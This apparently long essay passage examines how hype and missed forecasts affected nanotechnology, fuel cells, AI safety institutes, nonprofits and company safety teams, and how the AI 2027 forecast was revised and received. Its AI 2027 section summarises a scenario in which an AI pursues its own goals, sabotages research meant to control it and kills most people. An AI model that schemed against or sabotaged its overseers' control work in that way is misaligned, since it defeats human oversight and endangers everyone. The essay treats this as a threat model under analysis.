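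Most of the difference came from counting the full price of any product with a nanoscale part. Michael Berger's Nanowerk article *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes another consulting firm, Cientifica, which said that a $100 dose of a drug would count in full even if it contained ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. Berger compares this with pigments. American manufacturers bought perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion worth a year, but nobody included the value of everything painted or printed in the pigment market. He also notes that none of the forecasts included products built atom by atom, which were what Drexler had promised. A rival forecast, discussed in IEEE Spectrum's *Sales figures for nanomaterials constitute just one economic metric of nanotechnology*, put nanotechnology sales in 2015 at $26 billion.

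The NSF's announcement of success appears in Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. A new Lux survey had found that sales of "nano-enabled" products grew from $339 billion in 2010 to more than $1 trillion in 2013, two years ahead of the forecast the NSF had published. The NSF had also helped to pay for the survey. Lux's own forecast of $2.6 trillion in 2014 looked less accurate, since sales would have had to more than double in a year to reach it.

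Growth like this doesn't require much new nanotechnology. If a carmaker adds a coating worth a few dollars to a popular model, the full price of every car it sells can enter the count. The American figures show how much depends on the rule:

| What the count includes | Year | American sales |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that describe themselves as mainly doing nanotechnology research | 2017 | $42 billion |
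| A list of companies clearly in nanotechnology | 2022 | $67–83 billion |
| The same list plus microelectronics and semiconductors | 2022 | $268–297 billion |
| All "nano-enabled" products, by Lux's count | 2013 | $318 billion |

The first three figures come from Kiley (2023), in *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy*, an article for the initiative's own coordination office. American nanotechnology did not lose about three-quarters of its sales between 2013 and 2022, as a literal reading of the table would suggest. Kiley presents the lower figures as cautious, because they leave out many large companies that use nanotechnology without specialising in it.

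A forecaster can't easily miss a target while still free to choose how to measure it. The 2000 forecast would have been a real test if its makers had said in advance which sales would count and how much of a car's price they would attribute to its coating.

Some of nanotechnology's achievements do not depend on how its spending is counted. Tiny fatty particles carry the active ingredient in mRNA vaccines. The 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the developers of metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide or draw water from the air. But chemists first made these crystals in the late 1980s, before the National Nanotechnology Initiative existed. American agencies later funded some of the prizewinning research, and might well have done so without the nanotechnology label.

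### Why companies waited

A broad promise helps attract research money but gives a company little guidance on what to build. Alireza Parandian, Arie Rip and Haico te Kulve studied what they called waiting games around nanotechnology, in which firms hold back from a promising technology until somebody else moves first. For example, a materials supplier does not want to build a factory until it has customers, who do not want to redesign their products until they have a supplier.

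Suppose a supplier must spend $10 million on a factory and will earn $30 million if one manufacturer adopts its material. It should invest if it thinks the chance of adoption is better than one in three. If four independent companies must all commit before the product can work, each has to be about 76% likely to do so for the odds to reach one in three, so the companies can all believe in the technology and still decide to wait.

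Moving first could be expensive. The National Research Council cites an estimate that factories making carbon nanotubes were running at half capacity or less, probably at a loss. Van Lente argues that promises help strangers to coordinate, but this requires people to agree on something specific enough to act on. Audétat, citing Parandian's study, adds that a promise can produce results and still lose its backing if investors find it unattractive or it threatens established interests.

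Audétat also describes the opposite case, in which a field keeps its funding even though the promised breakthrough never comes. He thinks popularity helps, because officials find it hard to refuse a technology that everyone is talking about. He draws on research by Cynthia Selin and others on how people argue over whether a technological future is plausible. In nanotechnology, that argument often had little to do with what was happening in laboratories.

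### The budget since then

More than 60 countries started nanotechnology programmes after the United States did. By 2015 several, including Britain, had ended their central programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015). Some of these countries continued the research by moving it into areas such as health care.

The American nanotechnology budget peaked at $1.913 billion in 2010, then fell by a quarter to $1.435 billion in 2016. By 2024 it had recovered to $2.25 billion, a record in cash terms but still some 15 to 20% below the 2010 peak after inflation. These figures, which come partly from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), also depend on how each agency decides which of its projects involve nanotechnology. The council's chart leaves out $2.9 billion of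 supplementary spending in 2020 by an agency that prepares for medical emergencies, which is more than the whole initiative received in 2024.

For 2026 the president requested only $1.45 billion for nanotechnology, though Congress makes the final decision. The largest proposed cuts were at the National Institutes of Health, by about 40%, and at the NSF, by about two-thirds. The same budget proposed deep cuts to both agencies as a whole, while the defence department planned to spend more on nanotechnology. The request shows that a broad field can lose money even when no one is disappointed in it.

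In 2025 the National Academies recommended that Congress rename the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on shared laboratories and instruments, a goal it could meet without building a molecular assembler.

### What happened to the warning

Nanotechnology researchers kept their funding without having to explain a missed date. The new programme had set Drexler's goal aside years before 2015, and the fifty years he allowed have still not passed. The case is therefore poor evidence of how funders react when a timeline slips, but it is good evidence that a field can outlive its founding promise if it has something else to offer. Drexler had fewer alternatives to his original goal. He later moved to Oxford and wrote about the safety of advanced AI.

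Drexler was unusually easy to exclude because his promise and his warning concerned the same machine. Scientists who called the machine impossible rejected both, and could carry on with their own research. The scientific doubts were serious, so he might have received little money even if he had never frightened anyone, but the fear gave his critics another reason to keep their distance.

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball compares the old claims for nanotechnology with Silicon Valley's present ones and urges readers not to be fooled again. The comparison is weak in an important respect, because nobody has ever seen an assembler work, whereas many people already use AI systems and researchers can measure how they improve. Critics could dismiss Drexler's warning by denying that his machine was possible, but warnings about AI are much harder to dismiss because it is already on sale. AI companies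 are also openly trying to make their systems more capable, so officials cannot quietly replace that goal with a less ambitious one.

Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI safety than to AI as a whole. "Safety" is also a broad word that can cover anything from rude chatbots to the loss of human control, and some governments have already renamed their AI safety institutes. A funder could keep paying for AI safety while dropping the people who worry about the worst outcomes. Total spending would not show the change. The nanotechnology budget quadrupled between 2001 and 2010, even though almost none of it went to the machines that had made the word famous.

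## Which organisations does disappointment hurt?

Drexler lost his place in nanotechnology even as the field prospered. The history of fuel cells shows more clearly which members of a field suffer, because Swiss and Austrian researchers tracked the companies, conferences and funding programmes through a boom and the disappointment that followed.

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to produce electricity and heat, leaving only water. Carmakers wanted fuel cells to replace petrol engines. Heating manufacturers wanted to put them in cellars, where a unit could extract hydrogen from natural gas, heat the house and generate electricity. Newspapers in the German-speaking countries expected these units, known as stationary fuel cells, to go on sale soon after 2000.

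### The power station in the cellar

Ruef and Markard (2005) counted how often the main German-language newspapers wrote about fuel cells from 1994 to 2004. They also read the articles to see what people expected and how soon, because a fall in coverage could simply mean that journalists had lost interest. They counted the days of specialist conferences each year as a rough measure of what engineers were doing. Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, added company projects and public funding to these measures.

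Newspaper coverage of fuel cells rose steeply from 1997 and peaked in 2001. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung alone ran 120 articles on them that year, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Some manufacturers had expected to start selling fuel-cell heaters in 2001 and failed to, but this did them little visible harm while enthusiasm was still high. Newspapers did not hold the delay against them and kept predicting success within a few years.

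The mood around fuel cell heaters changed in 2002. The following year, a managing director of Vaillant, a German boiler manufacturer, said the heaters were still too heavy and too expensive. They would have to cost about €1,000 per kilowatt to compete, and he did not know when that would happen. One newspaper article reported an actual cost of €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt and a lifetime of about two years, compared with twenty for ordinary boilers. Coverage fell sharply, and people stopped expecting a launch before 2010.

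Fuel cell engineering continued even though the timeline slipped by nine years and newspaper coverage collapsed. Conference activity peaked a year after the coverage and then settled at an only moderately lower level. Before about 2000, only Vaillant and a Swiss firm, Sulzer Hexis, had been developing fuel cell heaters. Several more companies joined during the boom, and most carried on after it. By 2007, Konrad and Ruef had no news of two of the ten industrial projects they followed. Siemens and its partners abandoned a larger power plant in 2002, but only because nobody sold a gas turbine small enough to go with it. The researchers concluded that the disappointment had left innovation largely unaffected.

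Delay accounts for some of this, since organisers may need up to two years to plan a conference and a project that has started usually runs for its agreed term. But it is a poor explanation for work still going on six years after the peak.

### Why the work continued

Part of the explanation is that people held several kinds of expectation about fuel cells, and the slip damaged only some of them. Specific expectations concern a single product or project, such as one company's plan to sell a heater in 2001. Generalised expectations concern a type of technology, such as the belief that fuel cell heaters will soon be cheap enough for ordinary houses. Frames are the broader aims behind both, which for stationary fuel cells included protecting the climate, securing the energy supply and competing with other countries. After 2001 people expected much less of the heaters in the near future, but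 they still wanted clean and secure energy, and fuel cells still looked like a plausible way to get it.

The boom had also created institutions that outlasted it. Konrad and Ruef list 19 recurring fuel cell events in the region. The number of one-off conferences rose and fell much as the number of newspaper articles did, but the recurring events kept attracting enough people to continue. Engineers and officials had also formed networks, committees and associations. By 2005 almost every German state had its own funding programme for hydrogen and fuel cells, many started in 2002 or later. The promise-requirement cycle had by then turned promises into commitments, so officials still had budgets to spend and researchers still had projects to finish when the newspapers lost interest.

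In 2007, well into the disappointment, the German government began a national programme for hydrogen and fuel cells. The IEA's *National Innovation Programme for Hydrogen and Fuel Cell Technology* puts the programme's first phase at €1.4 billion over ten years, with industry expected to provide about half. The transport ministry's share was €500 million, according to PtJ, a German agency that manages research funding.

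Budde and Konrad (2019), in *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations*, followed the German policy debate from 1994 to 2011. They found that fuel cells won substantial government support only once people linked them to wider plans for the energy system, and that hopes for the technology alone were not enough. Officials also deliberately tried to keep support steady in case expectations changed, and mostly succeeded.

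All this shows that people kept working, but not that they succeeded or that their organisations deserved to survive. Bento (2015), in *Investment in the infrastructure for hydrogen passenger cars*, reports that by May 2013 Japan had more than 40,000 fuel cell units running in homes, with the help of subsidies. A German trial had installed about 350 by 2012. Ruef and Markard mention that some specialists worried that lasting confidence in fuel cells could draw money away from other equipment that produced heat and power about as efficiently.

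### Hydrogen cars and a better rival

Disappointment hurt hydrogen cars more. In the late 1990s Daimler announced that it would sell them in 2004, and Honda, Toyota and General Motors made similar statements. The carmakers soon postponed the launch, blaming technical problems, the cost of fuel cells and the lack of filling stations. Bento also relays the suggestion that some of the gloomier announcements were meant to discourage governments from tightening emissions rules on the assumption that the technology was ready.

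By 2011 hydrogen technology developers were struggling to raise money, especially from private investors. Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that members of this community felt they were suffering for their own earlier overpromising. In *Competing expectations* (2011), a doctoral thesis on the hydrogen car, Bakker agrees that overpromising was largely to blame. This is unusually direct support for the view that overpromising ruins a field, because some of the people blaming it had presumably made the promises themselves.

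But hydrogen cars also had a strong new rival in battery cars. *Here today, gone tomorrow* (2012), a summary of research funded by the Austrian Science Fund, describes how enthusiasm for battery cars overtook enthusiasm for fuel cells. Private investors might have moved to batteries even if nobody had exaggerated hydrogen's prospects, and many of them had just lost money in the financial crisis.

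A frame protects a technology only while nothing else seems to serve the same purpose better. Battery cars also promised cleaner air and less dependence on oil, so investors could drop hydrogen and keep the goal. A frame can also make disappointment worse. The Austrian fund, the FWF, says the boom was possible only because people linked fuel cells to a future hydrogen economy, and linked that economy to solving climate change and resource scarcity. Björn Budde, one of the researchers, warned that greater hopes may bring deeper disappointment if the technology does not fulfil them quickly.

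Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that disappointment mostly affected places where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. The German record fits this, since a ministry with a ten-year programme is slower to leave than an investor who can sell shares tomorrow. However, governments are probably readier to make long commitments to technologies they have good reason to trust, and some of those would have survived anyway. Government support also isn't always steady. According to SCI's *Renewed faith in fuel cells*, the United States and some other governments cut their fuel cell research, and Ballard, a leading Canadian developer, pulled out of hydrogen vehicles.

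Disappointment hurt German heat pumps more than German fuel cells. According to Modern Power Systems, Andreas Willeke of the energy company E.ON told a fuel cell conference in London that companies had publicised and installed heat pumps far too early, in the 1980s. The pumps disappointed people and still lacked credibility some twenty years later, when much better ones were on sale. Willeke was urging his colleagues not to repeat the mistake, so he had reason to make the story vivid. People had bought the heat pumps but not the fuel cell heaters, which probably mattered because a bad product at home is harder to forget than a good one that never arrived.

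*Imagining a hydrogen economy* (Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer, 2025) identifies three waves of high expectations for hydrogen in just over 50 years. These revivals are encouraging for the idea, but an organisation working on hydrogen still has to pay its staff between waves.

### Why some organisations feel it more

Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, compared how different kinds of organisation in the stationary fuel cell field responded. They found that an organisation's sensitivity to changing expectations depended on at least three factors:

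1. *Strategic embedding*, or how the technology fits into what the organisation is trying to do. A boiler manufacturer that fears losing its main market to fuel cells has a reason to keep developing them. A large group with many businesses can drop them and hardly notice.
2. *Dependence on external legitimacy*, meaning the approval of outsiders such as funders, officials and the press. A firm that pays for research out of its own profits can ignore a bad year in the newspapers more easily than one that is looking for investors.
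3. *Role in the field.* A company that makes pumps can sell them to someone else, but an association set up to promote fuel cells has nothing else to promote.

Sulzer Hexis, which had installed more than 100 early units, may be an example of weak embedding. Its owner, Sulzer, was a Swiss engineering group whose main business was not heating. In October 2005, news broke that Sulzer Hexis would close and lay off its staff. Vaillant, whose main business was selling boilers, carried on.

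Konrad and her colleagues also found that the organisations' combined responses changed the speed and direction of innovation and who took part in it. An organisation can therefore suffer if its partners lose supporters, even if its own stay loyal.

### Applying this to AI safety

These factors come from heating companies, utilities and their funders. Applying them to AI safety organisations is an inference, and the fit is imperfect, since a safety organisation may welcome a delay. But safety organisations also depend on other people's beliefs about the future, and they differ widely in who pays them and for how long:

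| Kind of organisation | Who pays | Usual length of commitment | Who can change the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | One to four years | Ministers or the president |
| Grant-funded nonprofit | A few large donors | One to three years | Its board, with donors in mind |
| University group | Donors, research councils, the university | Up to five years, plus some permanent posts | Its leaders and the university |
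| Advocacy group | Donors, or occasionally an endowment | Anything from a month upwards | Its board |
| Company team | The company | As long as the company likes | The company's executives |

### The British institute changes its name

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government said it would maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, subject to spending reviews and as long as the institute still needed the money. This was a long commitment by government standards, but the conditions left a lot of room to withdraw. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the technology department, so ministers can redirect it without passing a law.

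Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the official reasons. The name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", although he also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse.

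Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the head of a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. He added that ministers could not ignore the possibility of risks "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. Losing control of AI therefore remained a concern after the name change, at least officially.

If Kyle was right that the work would stay the same, this was relabelling, in which researchers continue much the same work under a new name after the old one has lost favour. The change also presented the work as a matter of national security, which few politicians oppose. They can argue about whether AI needs to be "safe" if they suspect the word of covering censorship or excessive caution. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership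 with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw the partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI, which it considers dangerous in themselves.

The institute has done well financially under its new name. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced another £120 million for it. The Treasury argued that Britain would gain economically from AI only if it could withstand cyber, biological and other threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

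None of these reasons depends on when AGI arrives. If forecasters added ten years to their timelines tomorrow, criminals could still misuse existing models, and the Treasury could still make its case. The fuel cell studies suggest that this should protect the institute if timelines slip. They suggest less protection for any of its researchers who study how people might lose control of much more capable systems, because officials could decide that this work can wait while the rest continues.

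### The American institute changes its name twice

Joe Biden's administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick was much more hostile to the old institute than Kyle was to his. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

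The new centre would still test AI systems, through voluntary agreements with companies. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, study foreign AI systems, and resist what the department considered burdensome regulation by other countries. The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks, because a tester can show that a model helps someone break into a computer network, but it is much harder to show in advance that people will lose control of a model nobody has built yet.

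Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), written for an advocacy group that wants the government to oversee AI, said that the core mission continued under a new name. The group had an interest in keeping the centre alive, and therefore in describing it as something both parties could support. The centre's list of tasks partly supports both views, since the testing stayed but its purpose became more commercial.

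Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A law would make it harder for a later commerce secretary to abolish the centre, but Congress can authorise a programme without funding it, as fusion researchers found in the 1980s.

Meanwhile, the centre has weakened. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office and that it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tying an office to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may help it while officials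 expect such systems soon, but the name would be awkward if they stopped expecting them.

The United States and Britain both renamed their government institutes in the first half of 2025, when forecasts of near-term AGI were still popular, so missed dates did not cause the changes. A new American president and a British government looking for economic growth are better explanations. An institute can lose its mandate even when forecast timelines are getting shorter, so a future cut may not be a reaction to missed forecasts.

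### Nonprofits and their donors

Many independent safety nonprofits rely heavily on Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it changed its name partly to show that it now works with many donors. Most of its money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another important donor to the field. Early AI research also depended on a few funders, but these donors are private individuals who can start or stop giving without having to persuade a legislature.

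Most of these nonprofits exist only to serve their cause, so they will not drift away from it as Sulzer did from fuel cells. Their weakness is external legitimacy, because a handful of donors decide whether they can continue. These donors have thought about AI for many years and know that forecasts are uncertain, so a missed date would probably shock them less than it would a newspaper reader. But like the backers of early AI, they could all change their minds at once.

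Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth may also rise and fall together, because both were early investors in Anthropic. If people came to expect advanced AI much later, shares in AI companies would probably fall, and both donors could have less to give just as their grantees needed help. Fuel cell research had some protection from this because much of its public money came from taxes, which do not depend on the price of fuel cell shares.

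Nonprofits have already lost a major donor for reasons unrelated to timelines. By September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. Two months later FTX collapsed, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some organisations had already hired people with the money.

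The length of a grant matters most when disappointment is brief. Suppose a nonprofit has three equal three-year grants, one of which comes up for renewal each year. If all its donors stop renewing, it will still have two thirds of its income after one year and one third after two. A nonprofit with only one-year grants will have no income left after the first year. AI forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so donors who lost confidence in the first year could have regained it in the second, when only the nonprofit with longer grants would be certain to still exist.

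Bakker found that firms and governments choosing between new technologies tend to narrow their support when general expectations are low, partly because money is short. They also take a long list of options as a sign that none is convincing. If donors to AI safety do the same, a slip would hurt small groups with unusual ideas most, even if total funding barely changed. Whether narrowing support in this way would be sensible or a serious mistake depends on how good those ideas were.

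### University groups

Universities offer some of the longest commitments in AI safety. Stuart Russell has a permanent post at Berkeley and will keep his salary whatever happens to AGI forecasts. His Center for Human-Compatible AI depends more on outside money. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of about $11.4 million over five years, roughly as long as a doctorate takes. A donor who lost interest after two years would still have to let most of the students finish.

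A university group can also justify itself through its publications and teaching, much as fusion researchers justified their work as plasma physics after they lost their target date. A theorem about how machines learn human preferences is valuable whatever the timeline. But a group that justifies itself this way may drift towards whatever academic journals tend to publish.

But a group at a university also needs the university's approval, and a long grant is little use if the group cannot use it to hire or keep staff. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Drexler worked after he turned to AI, closed in April 2024 after nineteen years. It had donors, but according to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew its remaining staff's contracts.

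### Advocacy groups

Some advocacy groups live on small donations, but others are rich enough to outlast any plausible slip in timelines. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, received a cryptocurrency gift in 2021 that it valued at more than $600 million.

Money doesn't protect an advocacy group from losing its audience, however. Advocacy depends more on external legitimacy than other work does, because a campaign achieves nothing if nobody believes it, while an unpopular laboratory can still produce good research. Judging by the fuel cell evidence, a group that campaigns mainly on a near date for AGI should be the most exposed. One that campaigns on a broader frame, such as protecting children or requiring companies to test their products, still has an argument when the date passes. Advocacy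 groups can also change their frame more quickly than a laboratory can change its research, though their existing supporters may not follow them.

### Safety teams inside companies

A company team can have more money and computing power than any nonprofit, but it depends on executives who can change their minds. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to solve the central problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

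A slip did not cause this either, since OpenAI was releasing products quickly and expected more progress. But it shows that a four-year promise can mean little when the organisation that made it also decides whether to keep it. If a slip made investors impatient, executives would have a stronger reason to cut research that does not help sales. They would probably keep work that stops chatbots from insulting customers, because customers notice when it fails, but would find it easier to postpone work on systems that might not exist for ten years.

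How closely a team's work is tied to its company's strategy should therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic's founders gave safety as one of their reasons for starting the company, and it is part of how Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers. Closing its safety teams would therefore harm Anthropic more than it would harm a company that never made such claims. Even so, Anthropic needs investors, and its safety teams would end if the company failed.

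The work sometimes continues after a team closes. Hexis found a new owner after Sulzer gave it up, and by 2007 it was testing a new heater. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI to lead research on much the same problems.

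## The AI 2027 forecast: its revisions, its critics and the evidence so far

None of the cuts and closures at AI safety organisations followed a slip in AI forecasts. Forecasts did slip in 2025, however, and one group documented this unusually well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April, described in detail how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. The group later published each change in its views, so readers can compare what it said with what newspapers and officials took it to mean.

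Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, previously worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, drafted the first version in early 2024, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote later drafts to make them more engaging.

### The story and its date

The story begins in mid-2025, with AI systems getting better at programming. By early 2026, they help AI software improve 1.5 times as fast as it would with people working alone. A fictional American company called OpenBrain has almost automated its coding by early 2027, when China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AI then helps build better versions of itself and goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

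Staff notice signs that the AI has its own goals and is sabotaging research meant to control it. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and, with a lot of luck, build an AI that does what people want.

Lifland explained why the forecast was written as a story in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). People often said that AI might take over, but few had worked through how it would happen, and a concrete story gave critics something definite to disagree with. He also thought a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument.

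The scenario is set in 2027 partly because that was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when the work began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the original dates because shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Most of them still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, or close to it. Lifland's median was 2031, so he and Kokotajlo both thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

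### How the dates moved

The forecasters use three milestones, which newspapers and even careful readers have mixed up:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
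- *AGI*, in this group's usage, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
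| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The figures up to January 2026 come mostly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which traces both men's views back several years. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. The slip of about three and a half years during 2025 was small compared with that earlier change, although the 2070 figure was reconstructed later from a different question.

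Other forecasters also pushed back their timelines in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had thought progress that year might be unusually fast. When it was not, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI was unlikely to automate all AI research before 2028 without a large breakthrough.

The revisions changed direction in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied heavily on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people take to do various tasks and then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, rather than about every five and a half. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of task he thought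 an automated coder would need to handle reliably from three years to about one.

An update on 16 August moved the dates slightly earlier again. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of such a researcher by the end of 2028 at 50%.

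A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next large revision, because if she could, she should make it now. Changes that look erratic, as these do, can therefore be consistent with good forecasting. Kokotajlo's median moved later at each step through 2025, which might suggest that he was revising it too slowly, but the reversal in 2026 makes that explanation less convincing. The reversal also means that at least one of the large revisions moved the median further from the actual date, and nobody yet knows which.

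### The curve in the original model

Some of the 2025 slip came from a fault in the forecasting model. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the calculations behind the scenario. The main complaint concerned time horizons, because one version of the model assumed that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before.

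Strangely, that assumption makes the time horizon infinite after a fixed period, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes five months, the next four and a half and the next about four, all the doublings that could ever happen add up to 50 months. An AI that can do one-hour tasks today would reach tasks of a working month in about 27 months. An AI that can do only one-second tasks today would get there just 16 months later, whereas with a steady five-month doubling it would be almost five years behind.

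The model's answer therefore depended much more on the shape of the curve than on how good AI was at the time. titotal also found that the curve fitted past progress badly, and objected to people basing important life decisions on it. The forecasters chose this kind of curve because an AI that could do everything people do would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks. If such an AI ever exists, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. But this argument doesn't determine when the growth speeds up, or by how much.

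Lifland corrected the model and in July moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, both because of the corrections and because of a trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself described the time horizon method as having "huge weaknesses", including disagreement over the shape of the curve, and gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

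The newer method is easier to check because a reader who doubts the result can see which number to dispute. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He thought the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. That would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to about May 2028. The weakest number is probably the rate of doubling, since it rests largely on Anthropic employees' survey estimates of their own productivity.

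### What officials and newspapers heard

The first people to declare that the forecasts had failed did so in August 2025, well over a year before 2027, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

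Krishnan's claim was premature, because one disappointing product could not refute a forecast for 2027, let alone a median of 2028 or 2031. Sacks had a better argument. He said people who feared a rapid take-off had expected one company's AI to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. This was a fair test of part of the theory, and it did not require waiting until the forecast date. Both men worked for a government that wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so they had reason to welcome the news.

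In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his median was now around 2030. The group then published a new model, and newspapers covered the revised forecast in the winter. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". These reports gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

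Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since publication, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Readers would naturally conclude that he had moved his date by seven years, from 2027 to 2034, but those two dates aren't comparable. The first was the modal year, while the second came from running the new model with a middle value for each input. Those inputs were also Lifland's, which the group's website displayed by default.

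The AI Futures Project listed these errors in January 2026 and named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among the papers that had made them. It accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. It had added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year, but not until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

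Critics replied that the title *AI 2027* gave readers a date, whatever caveats were in the footnotes. The project's history partly supports them. The year in the title began as Kokotajlo's median, and the group kept it partly because changing it would have taken a lot of work. The forecasters never claimed to be confident about 2027, and the newspapers were wrong to suggest they had. But the group chose to write a story because stories seem more real than probabilities, so it was predictable that people would remember the date and forget the probabilities. Helen Toner's worry that bold forecasts would discredit more cautious people assumes that readers respond this way.

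### Grading the scenario before its date arrives

The scenario made many smaller predictions, so people can check it before the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, comparing how fast each measure was moving with its pace in the scenario. A score of 100% would mean that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 50% that it was half as fast.

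The forecasters estimated overall that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the take-off that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. Taking each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones first, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters thought these figures less reliable and preferred the lower one, although it made their scenario look less accurate.

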